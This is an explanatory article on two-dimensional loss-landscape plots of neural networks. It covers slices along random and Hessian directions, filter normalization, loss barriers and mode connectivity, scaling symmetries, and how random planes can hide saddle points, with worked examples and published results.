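# Two-dimensional loss-landscape plots of neural networks, hidden barriers and mode connectivity

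## What a loss landscape is and what a plot of it leaves out

The loss landscape of a neural network is its loss, a number that measures how badly it does on a set of examples, as a function of all its parameters. A network has anywhere from thousands to billions of parameters, so nobody can plot the whole function. Researchers instead plot the loss along one line through the space of parameters, or over one plane, and get a curve or a surface with hills and valleys. People use these plots to explain why training works, predict which solutions will do well on new data, and judge whether two solutions lie in the same valley. How well a plot supports these conclusions depends on which line or plane the researchers chose and how they treated all the other directions.

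The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron as a function that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed activation function. A network feeds the outputs of some neurons into others. If all its weights and biases are written as a list θ with n entries, each setting of the network is a point in n-dimensional space. Even for small image classifiers, n is large. The networks trained in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) include LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits and has 266,000 parameters, ResNet-20, which has 274,000, and VGG-16, which has 14.7 million.

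The training loss is an average over the m examples in the training data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, write it as

L(θ) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

where ℓ measures how well the network with parameters θ predicts the label yᵢ of example xᵢ. The test loss is the same average over examples that the network never trained on, and a network that does well there generalizes. These are two different functions of the same θ, so a point at the bottom of the training landscape can sit partway up a slope of the test landscape.

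The gradient of L at θ points in the direction of steepest increase, and gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly taking a small step in the opposite direction. Computing the exact gradient requires going through all the data, so in practice stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small batch of examples at each step. The batches come in random order, and many training programs also alter the examples at random. Researchers call this randomness SGD noise, and it makes two runs from the same starting point follow different trajectories. The point where a run ends with low loss is called a solution, or mode.

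The gradient of the loss is zero at both minima and saddle points. The loss falls in no direction from a minimum, but from a saddle point it rises in some directions and falls in others. The Hessian is the n-by-n matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along n mutually perpendicular directions, positive where the loss curves upward and negative where it curves downward. Sharpness, or how quickly the loss rises around a solution, is usually measured by the largest eigenvalue or the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. With a million parameters the Hessian has a trillion entries, so researchers compute these quantities without constructing the full matrix.

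### Slices

To draw a line through the landscape, pick a point θ and a direction d, which is another list of n numbers, and plot

f(a) = L(θ + a d)

as a varies. For a surface, pick a second direction e and plot

f(a, b) = L(θ + a d + b e).

To compare two trained networks A and B, set θ = A and d = B − A, so that a = 0 gives A and a = 1 gives B. Each point on the plot requires computing the loss over the data set. Li and colleagues say this computation is why early surface plots, which covered small regions and missed much of the structure, had low resolution.

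Papers often call such surfaces projections. Doknic and Möller (2022), in *FuNNscope*, object to the word, rightly. A projection would squash the whole landscape onto the plane, whereas these plots give the loss exactly on the plane and no information about the loss anywhere else. They prefer "slice", and compare it to an MRI image, which gives the densities on a single plane through a brain. They list five common ways of choosing where to cut:

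- along a direction from one point
- along the segment between two points
- along a curved path, such as the one that training took
- over a plane around one solution
- over a plane through two solutions, tilted so that a low-loss route between them comes into view

Their own tool draws a separate slice for each weight in the network, which comes much closer to a complete view. They built it for networks with a few dozen weights and left networks with millions of weights for future research.

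A slice and a Hessian summary at the same solution can give different impressions, because the slice covers a finite distance along a few directions and an eigenvalue describes curvature in an infinitesimal neighbourhood. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) compares solutions from two training algorithms, Adam and Muon. Adam's slices look more irregular than Muon's for the PointNet and DGCNN architectures, and both look regular for EGNN. The paper presents its slices as "qualitative local views" and treats slices and curvature summaries as complementary measurements of related properties, which seems about right for loss-landscape plots in general.

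### How little a plane covers

Many published surfaces use random directions, usually after filter normalization, which rescales each direction to match the size of the network's weights. In high-dimensional space, unlike in three dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, and this affects what a plot along random directions can show.

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. To see how big it typically is, hold one vector fixed along the first coordinate axis and choose the other at random with length 1. The cosine is then just the first coordinate of the random vector. Its n squared coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each has an average square of 1/n. For large n the first coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, and the average absolute value of such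 a quantity is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. So the typical absolute cosine is about

√(2/(πn)),

the figure that Li and colleagues give. For one million parameters it comes to 0.0008, an angle of about 89.95 degrees. Exceptions are rare. A bound in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) puts the chance of an absolute cosine above 0.0055, still a tiny number, at less than one in 20,000.

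By the same argument, a random plane captures on average 2/n of the squared length of a given displacement, such as the one from the start of training to its end. With a million parameters, that is two millionths, or about 0.14% of the length itself. Capturing half of the squared length would take about half a million random directions.

Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks, widened sixteenfold, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured accuracy along a straight line from the first network of each pair to a random point as far away as the second network. Accuracy barely changed along the whole line. When they put the random point five times as far away, accuracy stayed nearly constant for a short range and then fell sharply. The curve was different toward the second network, after they had reordered its neurons to match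 the first. A tenth of the way along, test accuracy was on average 0.181 percentage points higher than at the start, compared with a change of 0.002 points in the random direction.

That effect is small, but Frankle and colleagues found a very large one. They trained two copies of the same initial network with different SGD noise, then evaluated networks along the line segment between the two trained copies. For every architecture they tried except LeNet, the error in the middle rose to the level of random guessing. Their networks and distances differ from those of Kiss and colleagues, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, someone who had looked only at random directions around a solution would have no reason to expect such a barrier.

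### Measuring a barrier

The usual measure of such a hill is the loss barrier. For a straight segment from A to B, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, define it, following earlier work, as

max over t from 0 to 1 of { L((1−t)A + tB) − [(1−t)L(A) + tL(B)] }.

The first term is the loss of the network a fraction t of the way from A to B. The term in square brackets is what the loss would be there if it changed linearly from its value at A to its value at B. The barrier is the largest amount by which the first term exceeds the bracketed one. For a curved path, the path's point at t replaces (1−t)A + tB. Two solutions are mode connected if some continuous path between them has a barrier near zero, and linearly mode connected if the straight segment does.

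Definitions of the barrier differ in what they subtract. Frankle and colleagues, who measure error rate rather than loss, take the peak minus the mean of the two endpoints, as do Kiss and colleagues. The definitions agree when the endpoints are equally good but can differ otherwise. For example, if the loss climbs steadily from 0 at A to 1 at B, the formula above gives a barrier of 0, while the peak-minus-mean version gives 0.5 even though there is no hill. In practice, Frankle and colleagues evaluate 30 evenly spaced points on the segment and treat anything under two percentage points of error as no barrier.

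Barriers in loss and in accuracy can differ. Ito and colleagues point out that multiplying all of a classifier's raw output scores by a positive constant changes its loss but not its predicted labels.

### A ring-shaped valley

The simplest landscape in which a straight line misleads has two parameters, x and y, and the loss

V(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)².

V is zero on the circle of radius 1 and positive everywhere else, so the landscape is a ring-shaped valley with a hill in the middle. Put one solution at A = (−1, 0) and the other at B = (1, 0). The segment between them consists of the points (2t − 1, 0), and along it

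V = ((2t − 1)² − 1)² = 16 t² (1 − t)².

Along the straight line from A to B, V is 0 at both ends and peaks at 1 when t = 1/2, so the barrier is 1. The semicircle (−cos πt, sin πt) also runs from A to B, but x² + y² = 1 for every t, so V is zero the whole way and the barrier along this path is 0. Its only disadvantage is that it is longer, with length π instead of 2.

The Hessian at B has eigenvalue 8 in the x direction and 0 in the y direction. At B, the valley floor runs along y, while the straight line to A runs along x, the direction in which the loss rises most steeply.

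The hill on the segment is an apparent barrier, which is a loss barrier on one slice that another path avoids. Mistaking it for a real obstacle is one of the two errors a reader of these plots can make. This is easy to do because apparent and real barriers can look identical.

*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) considers a very small network that multiplies its input by one weight, u, and then by another, v. With a single training example whose input and correct output are both 1, the loss is |1 − uv|, and every pair of weights with uv = 1 is a perfect solution. On the straight line from the solution (k, 1/k) to the solution (1/k, k), the loss is t(1 − t)(k − 1/k)², where t is the fraction of the distance covered. This loss peaks at about 24.5 for k = 10, and the peak grows without limit as k does. The curve uv = 1 connects the same two solutions at zero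 loss. The paper uses an example of this kind to prove that straight-line barriers can be arbitrarily large.

The segment between the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has a barrier of 1, and no other path avoids it. Every path between them must pass through u = 0, where the loss is 1 for any value of v.

Adding a second hidden neuron, with weights u₂ and v₂ that are zero at both endpoints, changes the loss to |1 − u₁v₁ − u₂v₂|. On the path u₁ = v₁ = cos πt, u₂ = v₂ = sin πt, the two products are cos² πt and sin² πt. They add up to 1, so the loss is zero all the way from one endpoint to the other. The barrier no longer separates the endpoints, but a plot over u₁ and v₁ that holds u₂ and v₂ at zero still shows it, exactly as it did before the neuron was added.

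Full-sized networks have many spare directions of this kind. Because earlier researchers had found curved low-loss paths between independently trained image classifiers, Frankle and colleagues expect such paths between all the networks they examined, including pairs where the error along the straight line between them rises to the level of random guessing.

### Fixing, minimizing and averaging

Anyone who draws a low-dimensional plot has to decide how to handle the variables it leaves out, and usually does so without comment. The ring is also a useful example of this, because plotting V against x alone requires deciding what to do with y.

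A slice holds y fixed, and slices at different values of y can have different shapes while all being correct plots of the same landscape. At y = 0 the curve is (x² − 1)², which has two wells with a hill of height 1 between them. At y = 0.6 it is (x² − 0.64)², with the wells closer together and a hill of height 0.41. At y = 1 it is x⁴, a single well with no hill.

Another option is to choose the y with the lowest loss for each x. Between x = −1 and x = 1 there is always a y on the circle, so the minimized curve is flat at zero and the hill disappears. For a network, this would mean re-optimizing all the remaining parameters at every point on the plot. This method can also hide a real barrier. Suppose high loss blocked the upper right and lower left quarters of the circle. Each x between −1 and 1 would still have a zero-loss y, on the upper arc for negative x and on the lower arc for positive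 x, so the minimized curve would still be flat. But the two open arcs do not touch, so no zero-loss path would connect A to B. This is a hidden barrier, an obstacle to training that the plotted slice or path does not show.

The remaining option is to average over y, weighting each value by how often a noisy training run would visit it. Noise keeps a run moving around near the valley floor, with more room to move where the walls are gentle than where they are steep. On the perfect ring, the curvature across the valley is 8 everywhere, so a run with equal noise in all directions would favour no part of the circle. Plotted against x, it would still appear less often in the middle, because the stretch from x = −0.5 to x = 0.5 covers half of the width but only a third of the circle, so the average depends on the coordinate it is plotted against. If the walls were steeper at the top of the ring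 than at A and B, the noise would tend to push a run back toward the ends, even though the loss along the circle would still be exactly zero. This is an entropic barrier, and neither a slice along the valley floor nor a minimized curve would reveal it.

In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) report that trained networks have barriers of this kind. They found that curvature rises systematically with distance from the minima along low-loss paths between solutions, and that this biases noisy training back toward the endpoints even where the loss stays nearly flat. They also found that these barriers persist longer than barriers in the loss itself.

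## Random directions and filter normalization

Most loss surfaces drawn around a single trained network follow a procedure from Li and colleagues. Other researchers had already plotted the loss along random directions, but Li and colleagues added a rule for how long each part of a direction should be. Without such a rule, two plots of equivalent networks can look completely different.

### The procedure

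1. Take the parameters θ of a trained network as the centre of the plot.
2. Draw two directions, δ and η, with as many entries as θ has. Each entry is an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution.
3. Rescale each direction d one filter at a time. If θᵢⱼ is the jth filter of layer i and dᵢⱼ is the matching part of the direction, replace dᵢⱼ with dᵢⱼ · ‖θᵢⱼ‖ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖.
4. Set the entries that belong to batch normalization to zero.
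5. Compute L(θ + aδ + bη) at every point of a grid of values of a and b.
6. Draw contour lines of equal loss, or a surface.

A filter is the block of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer. In a fully connected layer, Li and colleagues treat the weights that feed one neuron as its filter. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. After step 3, each filter in the direction has the same norm as the corresponding filter in the network, so moving to a = 0.1 shifts every filter by a tenth of its norm.

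Step 4 concerns batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each filter's output to a standard mean and variance. The trained network stores running averages of the original means and variances. On a random plane, Li and colleagues leave all the batch-normalization values as they were after training. On a line between two trained networks, they interpolate the running averages along with the weights, because otherwise the ends of the line would not reproduce the two networks' losses.

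Computing time grows with the number of grid points. Li and colleagues mostly used grids of 51 by 51, which took about an hour for ResNet-56 on a workstation with four graphics processors. Their most detailed surface used a grid of 251 by 251, about 24 times as many points. Chatzimichailidis, Pfreundt and colleagues (2019) measured 320 seconds for a grid of 50 by 50 and 1,890 seconds for 100 by 100 with *GradVis*, a software package for such plots.

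### Why the directions need rescaling

Many networks use the activation function relu(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Doubling a positive or negative input doubles the output, so a network can carry the same function with very different weights. Take

f(x) = w₂ relu(w₁x).

The weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x for positive x. If the correct output is x and the loss is 0.5(f − x)², evaluated at x = 1, both networks have zero loss. Adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the output of the (1, 1) network to 1.1 and its loss to 0.005. The same change raises the output of the (10, 0.1) network to 2 and its loss to 0.5, a hundred times as much. Increasing w₂ by 10% instead raises both outputs to 1.1 and both losses to 0.005.

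The Hessian has the same problem. At any solution with w₁w₂ = 1, its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂², so the largest is 2 for the first network and 100.01 for the second. The largest eigenvalue is the usual measure of sharpness, and by that measure the second network is about 50 times as sharp as the first, although both compute the same function. Filter normalization removes the difference here because each weight is its own filter. A step of a multiplies each weight by 1 + a or 1 − a, so for a given step the loss depends only on the original product w₁w₂, which is 1 for both networks.

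The general construction comes from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017). In a network with one hidden layer of relu neurons and no biases, let θ₁ be the weights into the hidden layer and θ₂ the weights out of it. For any α > 0, the parameters (αθ₁, θ₂/α) give the same function. Under this rescaling, the Hessian block for θ₁ is divided by α², the block for θ₂ is multiplied by α², and the mixed blocks don't change. Unless the Hessian at a minimum is zero, some choice of α makes its largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. Dinh and colleagues extend this to networks with biases and to deeper networks, where the factors for the layers only have to multiply to 1. They also show that rescaling can make many eigenvalues large together, at least as many as the rank of the Hessian minus the number of weights in the smallest layer.

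Other definitions of flatness also fail in the analysis by Dinh and colleagues. One is the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. This volume is infinite for every minimum with nonzero layers, because the region extends forever along the curve that α traces, so it cannot distinguish between these minima. Another is the highest loss within a fixed distance ε of the minimum. Shrinking θ₁ until its norm is ε, while growing θ₂ to compensate, gives an equivalent minimum that lies within ε of a network whose first layer is zero. That network gives the same output for every input and usually has a high loss, so the new minimum counts as sharp. Dinh and colleagues concluded that flatness cannot explain generalization unless the parametrization is specified.

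The scaling symmetry holds for individual neurons as well as whole layers. *Normalized Flat Minima* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2019) scales a single hidden neuron by dividing its incoming weights by α and multiplying its outgoing weights by α. A layer of m neurons therefore has m independent scaling factors, and every combination of them gives the same function. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes degeneracies in the loss surface as "partly induced by the representation". With batch normalization, a filter can change length without any compensation elsewhere, because the normalization divides the length out.

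### Batch size and the sharpness that weight decay reversed

Li and colleagues showed that this can mislead people in practice. They trained VGG-9, a nine-layer image classifier with batch normalization, on CIFAR-10, once with batches of 128 images and once with batches of 8,192, about 16% of the training data. They then plotted the loss along the straight line through the two solutions.

Without weight decay, the small-batch solution sat in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a narrow one. This agreed with a common view at the time, that small batches find flat minima, which generalize better. Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights toward zero throughout training, and the large-batch solution looked much flatter than the small-batch one. The small-batch network had the lower test error in both cases, so the width of the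 valley on this line did not predict which network generalized better.

The lengths of the weight vectors explain the reversal. Both runs lasted the same number of epochs, or passes through the data, but they made different numbers of updates. With 50,000 training images, a batch size of 128 gives about 390 updates per epoch, and a batch size of 8,192 gives six or seven. Without weight decay, the weights grew steadily during training, so the small-batch run ended with larger weights. With weight decay, each update also shrank the weights, and the small-batch run ended with smaller ones. When Li and colleagues plotted the weight norm against updates instead of epochs, it changed at the same pace for both batch sizes.

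The network with larger weights looks flatter because a step of a given length changes its weights by a smaller proportion. The line plot therefore mostly reflected the overall size of the weights, which batch normalization makes irrelevant to what these networks compute.

Li and colleagues then plotted each solution separately along filter-normalized random directions, and the large differences in sharpness disappeared. The large-batch minima still looked sharper, "although not dramatically so", and had higher test error. They also compared batches of 128 and 4,096 for ResNet-56 and found the same conflict between unnormalized sharpness and test error. With SGD, the larger batch raised test error from 8.26% to 13.93% without weight decay and from 5.89% to 10.59% with it.

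This experiment is strong evidence against comparing unnormalized plots, but weaker evidence that filter-normalized plots show the right thing. Li and colleagues defend their scaling partly by pointing out that the sharpness it produces tracks test error, and then cite the same plots as evidence that sharpness tracks test error. The argument from symmetry avoids this circularity, but it shows only that a fair comparison must cancel irrelevant scaling, not that sharpness then predicts generalization. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) reports cases where sharper minima did better on data from a different distribution, even with scale-adjusted measures.

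### Depth, skip connections and width

The best-known pictures from Li and colleagues compare architectures. The team trained ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers on CIFAR-10, along with plain networks of the same depths made by removing the ResNets' skip connections. A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. All runs lasted 300 epochs and used SGD with momentum, weight decay and batches of 128.

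With 20 layers, the networks with and without skip connections had similar smooth bowls around the solution. With 56 layers, the plain network's surface had irregular hills and hollows, and over large areas the gradient did not point toward the centre. With 110 layers, it was even more irregular and rose steeply in every plotted direction. The networks with skip connections kept their smooth bowls at every depth, and the contour for a loss of 0.1 had almost the same size and shape at 20 layers as at 110. DenseNet, which uses a different kind of skip connection, also had a smooth surface.

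Li and colleagues also widened the 56-layer networks by factors of two, four and eight. The wider networks had smoother surfaces and flatter minima, and adding skip connections flattened the minima further.

The networks ended training with these errors:

| Network | Initial learning rate | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.1 | 0.29% | 7.37% |
| ResNet-20 without skips | 0.1 | 0.56% | 8.18% |
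| ResNet-56 | 0.1 | 0.05% | 5.89% |
| ResNet-56 without skips | 0.1 | 6.49% | 13.31% |
| ResNet-56 without skips | 0.01 | 0.70% | 10.83% |
| ResNet-110 | 0.1 | 0.04% | 5.79% |
| ResNet-110 without skips | 0.01 | 8.73% | 16.44% |

Li and colleagues used the plots to propose an explanation of why some networks train easily. Each surface had a roughly convex region of low loss surrounded by an irregular region of high loss. A network with standard initialization usually starts with a loss below 2.5 (guessing all ten classes with equal probability gives ln 10, or about 2.3). In the smooth plots, the convex region extends up to a loss of 4 or more, so training would probably start inside it and never reach the irregular region. In the plots of deep plain networks, the convex region ends at a lower loss, so training would probably start outside it, where gradients are not very informative. Li and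 colleagues add that SGD could not train a 156-layer plain network at all, even with very low learning rates.

Every slice through a convex function is convex, so the irregular slices prove that the full landscapes of the deep plain networks are not convex. A convex slice does not prove that the full landscape is convex, so Li and colleagues checked the smooth-looking regions separately with Hessian eigenvalues.

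The explanation of trainability assumes that the landscape near the starting point resembles the part of the plotted plane with a similar loss. This may be true, but the plots don't test it, because each is centred on the end of training and almost none of the displacement from the starting point lies in a random plane. A direct test would be to plot the loss around the starting points, or to start runs from chosen places inside and outside the convex region.

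The two runs of ResNet-56 without skip connections used the same architecture, data and weight decay, so they were minimizing the same function. Lowering the initial learning rate cut the training error from 6.49% to 0.70%. An irregular landscape may make training harder, but the result also depends a great deal on the training algorithm.

Part of the contrast between depths may come from how filter normalization defines a step. A filter-normalized step changes every layer at once by the same proportion, and these changes can accumulate through more layers in a deeper network. In a chain of K weights all equal to 1, raising each by 10% multiplies the output by 1.1 to the power K, which is about 7 for 20 layers and about 36,000 for 110. Real steps are random and batch normalization limits the growth, so this example exaggerates the effect. Still, this accumulation alone could make a plain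 110-layer network look steeper than a 20-layer one.

The link to test error also needs care, because much of what looks like poor generalization in the plain 110-layer network is poor training. That network has the worst test error in the table, but it also failed to fit 8.73% of its training data. Its test error exceeds its training error by 7.7 points, close to the 7.6-point gap for the plain 20-layer network, which has a smooth surface.

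### Filters, layers or single weights

Li and colleagues compared filter normalization with a layer-wise version, which gives each layer of the direction the same norm as the corresponding layer of the network. They prefer filter normalization because layer-wise scaling failed in one VGG-9 comparison, where the solution with the flatter curve had the higher test error. That is weak evidence, but layer-wise scaling also spreads the random change across a layer's filters regardless of their norms, so filters with small norms change by a larger proportion than those with large norms.

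In *ASAM*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) require that if a rescaling of the weights leaves the loss unchanged, the allowed perturbations must rescale in the same way. They exclude layer-wise normalization because it fails this condition, and accept filter-wise and element-wise normalization. Element-wise normalization multiplies each entry of the direction by the absolute value of the corresponding weight.

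Filter-wise normalization, however, meets the condition only when every weight in a filter changes by the same factor. For example, a network with two hidden neurons, incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weights (0.5, 0.5) computes f(x) = x for positive x. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the outgoing weights become (0.05, 0.5). These two weights form a single filter of the output neuron, but only one of them has shrunk. If only this filter moves, by a tenth of its length along a direction with equal entries, the same squared loss at x = 1 as before rises to 0.005 for the original network and 0.076 for the rescaled one, fifteen times as much.

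| Directions scaled by | Cancels rescaling of whole layers | Cancels rescaling of one filter before batch normalization | Cancels rescaling of one neuron against the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or one overall length | no | no | no |
| Layer | yes | no | no |
| Filter | yes | yes | only for the incoming weights |
| Single weight | yes | yes | yes |

The filter-wise rule handles the most important symmetry in the networks that Li and colleagues plotted, because batch normalization follows their convolutional filters. In a ReLU network without batch normalization, the rule is an approximation. Tsuzuku and colleagues handle the neuron-by-neuron symmetry by assigning each weight a scale equal to the product of one number for its row of the weight matrix and one for its column.

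Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have symmetries that rescaling cannot cancel. In *Hide & Seek*, Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue that existing sharpness measures fail for transformers because of the symmetries in their attention layers. An attention layer compares two inputs by multiplying one by a query matrix and the other by a key matrix, then taking the inner product of the results. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix *A*, and the key matrix by the inverse of *A*'s transpose, leaves every comparison unchanged. This mixes weights instead of just rescaling them, so matching filter norms does not undo it.

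Published practice varies more than the citations suggest. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which studies networks built from logic gates, describes its method as the procedure of Li and colleagues but scales each whole direction to length 1, which cancels none of the symmetries in the table. *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2025) balances its directions across layers and computes the loss on one fixed batch. This takes much less compute but plots the landscape of that batch instead of the full training set. In *Intriguing Properties of Dynamic Sampling Networks* (2025), some layers start with all their weights at zero. Scaling by weight norms would give those layers a direction of zero and leave them out of the plot, so the paper uses information from gradient updates instead.

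### The plotted range and the random draw

Anyone making such a plot also has to choose how far to extend the axes, and without normalization the choice is nearly arbitrary. A Gaussian direction with a million entries has a length of about 1,000, so an axis from −1 to 1 covers about a thousand times the distance it would if the direction had length 1. Li and colleagues had to redraw their unnormalized curves from −0.2 to 0.2 to make the area around the minimum readable.

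Filter normalization gives the axes a common unit but does not determine how far they should extend. In a filter with many weights, the random part is nearly perpendicular to the trained part. At a = 1 the two parts have equal length, so half of the filter's squared length is noise. At a = 0.1 the noise makes up about 1%. A plot that extends to a = 1 therefore mostly shows heavily damaged networks, and a bowl that looks smooth at that scale could contain structure too small for the grid to resolve.

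The plot can also vary with the random draw. Li and colleagues drew ten filter-normalized directions for VGG-9 and got curves of very similar shape. Repeated surface plots for ResNet-56 without skip connections differed visibly in detail, but all were irregular. However, in *Understanding Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models in Solving Partial Differential Equations*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2021) call the dependence on the draw a "significant limitation" and report that existing methods often gave them inconsistent results.

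Wu and colleagues study networks that solve differential equations, with a loss that measures either an energy or the squared error in the equation. They compute a roughness index to replace visual judgement. Along each of many random directions, they add up the rises and falls of the loss, then divide by the height of the curve and the width of the plotted interval. The index measures how much this quantity varies between directions. By this index, the energy loss was rougher around its minima than the squared-error loss, although the index depends on the size of the neighbourhood.

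Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, compared the same two kinds of loss and found that their landscapes were often similar, smooth and apparently convex near the solution. The two papers used different activation functions and judged the surfaces differently, so their results do not strictly conflict, but they do not establish which loss generally has the smoother landscape.

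Ten random directions can also give similar loss curves even if a few other directions have very different curvature. The curvature along a random direction is a weighted average of all the Hessian eigenvalues. With a million parameters, that average barely changes from one draw to the next, and a few very different eigenvalues may not visibly affect it.

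## How a random plane hides saddle points, and what other planes show

A network can finish training at a saddle point and still appear to be at the bottom of a bowl when the loss is plotted on a random plane. A random direction combines all the directions in the landscape, so if the loss rises along most of them, the rise outweighs any fall. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, worked out when this happens and found it in two trained image classifiers.

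### What a random direction measures

Take the line θ + a d through a trained network θ, and let H be the Hessian there. The curvature of the plotted curve at a = 0 is

dᵀHd = Σ Hᵢⱼ dᵢ dⱼ,

summed over all pairs i and j. If the entries of d are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the product dᵢdⱼ averages 0 when i and j differ and 1 when they are the same. Only the diagonal entries of H survive the averaging, so the expected curvature is the trace of H, which is also the sum of its eigenvalues κ₁ + … + κₙ. Positive and negative curvatures cancel in this sum.

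To see how much single draws vary, describe d by its components z₁, …, zₙ along the eigenvectors of H. A Gaussian vector has no preferred orientation, so these components are also independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and

dᵀHd = Σ κᵢ zᵢ².

Each zᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the plotted curvature has variance 2 Σ κᵢ².

A surface plot needs a second random direction, e. The curvatures at the surface's centre are the eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix with dᵀHd and eᵀHe on the diagonal and dᵀHe off it. Over random draws, the off-diagonal entries average zero and the diagonal entries each average the trace of H. The average surface is therefore a round bowl, a round dome or flat, but never a saddle.

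Filter normalization changes how much each filter counts in the sum but doesn't prevent the cancellation. A filter with m weights and norm r contributes r²/m times the trace of its block of the Hessian.

Li and colleagues described the curvatures in a random plot as weighted averages of the curvatures of the full landscape. Böttcher and Wheeler object that they are weighted averages of the Hessian's entries. The two formulas above show that both descriptions are correct, at least along a line. On a plane, the direction of greatest curvature depends on H, so the weights on the eigenvalues no longer follow the simple distribution that Li and colleagues give, but they still cannot be negative. A downward curve in the plot therefore proves that H has a negative eigenvalue. An upward curve shows only that the positive curvatures outweigh the negative ones, as Li and colleagues themselves warned.

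### A saddle that looks like a bowl

Böttcher and Wheeler test this on a function of 1,001 parameters,

L = ½ θ₁₀₀₁ (θ₁² + … + θ₈₀₀² − θ₈₀₁² − … − θ₁₀₀₀²),

at the point where the last parameter is 1 and all the others are 0. The gradient there is zero. The Hessian has 800 eigenvalues of +1, 200 of −1 and one of 0. (The 2022 paper prints 500 negative entries by mistake. Böttcher and Wheeler (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks*, give the right number.)

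The curvature along a random line has mean 800 − 200 = 600 and standard deviation √(2 × 1,000), or about 45. A line that curved downward would be more than 13 standard deviations below the mean. On a random plane, the larger curvature averages about 640 and the smaller about 560, so the plot is a nearly round bowl. In practice, a random plane would never show the saddle, even though the loss falls along 200 of the 1,001 directions.

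A much smaller imbalance can also hide a saddle. With 1,000 positive and 800 negative directions, only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes showed one. Random planes usually show a saddle only when the numbers of positive and negative directions are almost equal, and even with 500 of each they often fail to. For a large balanced saddle, the share of planes that miss it is 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%, and the 2024 chapter reports about 30% from simulation. The 2022 paper gives 25% because it multiplies probabilities as if a plane's two curvatures were independent, but they tend to shift up or down together.

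Averaging over many planes doesn't reliably reveal a saddle. For the balanced saddle, averaging the two-by-two matrices gives the zero matrix, which looks like flat ground. Averaging the larger and smaller curvatures separately gives one positive and one negative number, which indicates a saddle. For the 800-to-200 example, both methods indicate a minimum.

Random slices are good for estimating the Hessian's trace. Böttcher and Wheeler fitted parabolas to the loss at 50 points along each random line and averaged the curvatures. This estimate converged about as fast as the standard Hutchinson's method, which uses second derivatives to compute dᵀHd for each random direction d. Both methods needed many draws. In the two examples, it took between 1,000 and 10,000 planes to bring the errors in the averaged matrix entries below about 2 to 4. The parabola method avoids second derivatives but requires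 choosing an interval short enough for the loss to be nearly quadratic.

For many trained networks the trace is positive. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also uses the Hessian to explain why loss rises steadily as Gaussian noise perturbs the weights. A positive trace accounts for the start of that rise, but training does not guarantee a positive trace. In *Landscaper*, Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026) estimated the trace for 20 networks that predict molecular properties, covering two architectures and ten properties, and half of the estimates were negative. Some of these were close enough to zero to be estimation error, but one was −8,611. If that figure is right, a typical plot along unnormalized random directions would show that trained network at a local maximum of the loss.

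Random planes also hide flat directions. *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2019) models the low-loss region as a set of long wedges that extend far in some directions and are narrow in others. From a point on a wedge, the loss rises at about the same rate in all random directions. This follows from the formula for dᵀHd, because even if 90% of the eigenvalues were exactly zero, a random direction would still have about a tenth of its squared length along the eigenvectors of the other 10%, and the loss would rise.

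### Hessian directions in two image classifiers

Böttcher and Wheeler suggest plotting the loss along the eigenvectors of the Hessian H with the largest and smallest eigenvalues instead. They find these eigenvectors without constructing H, because differentiating the inner product of the gradient with a fixed vector v gives Hv. An iterative method uses such products to find the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, λ, and its eigenvector. Subtracting λv from each product subtracts λ from every eigenvalue, so the eigenvalue at the opposite end of the range becomes the largest in magnitude, and a second run of the method finds it.

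They applied this to two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD:

| Network | Parameters | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Ratio of magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 855,770 | −16.4 | 5,007.9 | 0.33% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6,956,298 | −109.1 | 1,937.5 | 5.6% |

Both networks appear to be at a minimum of the training and test loss along filter-normalized random directions, but at a saddle along the Hessian directions.

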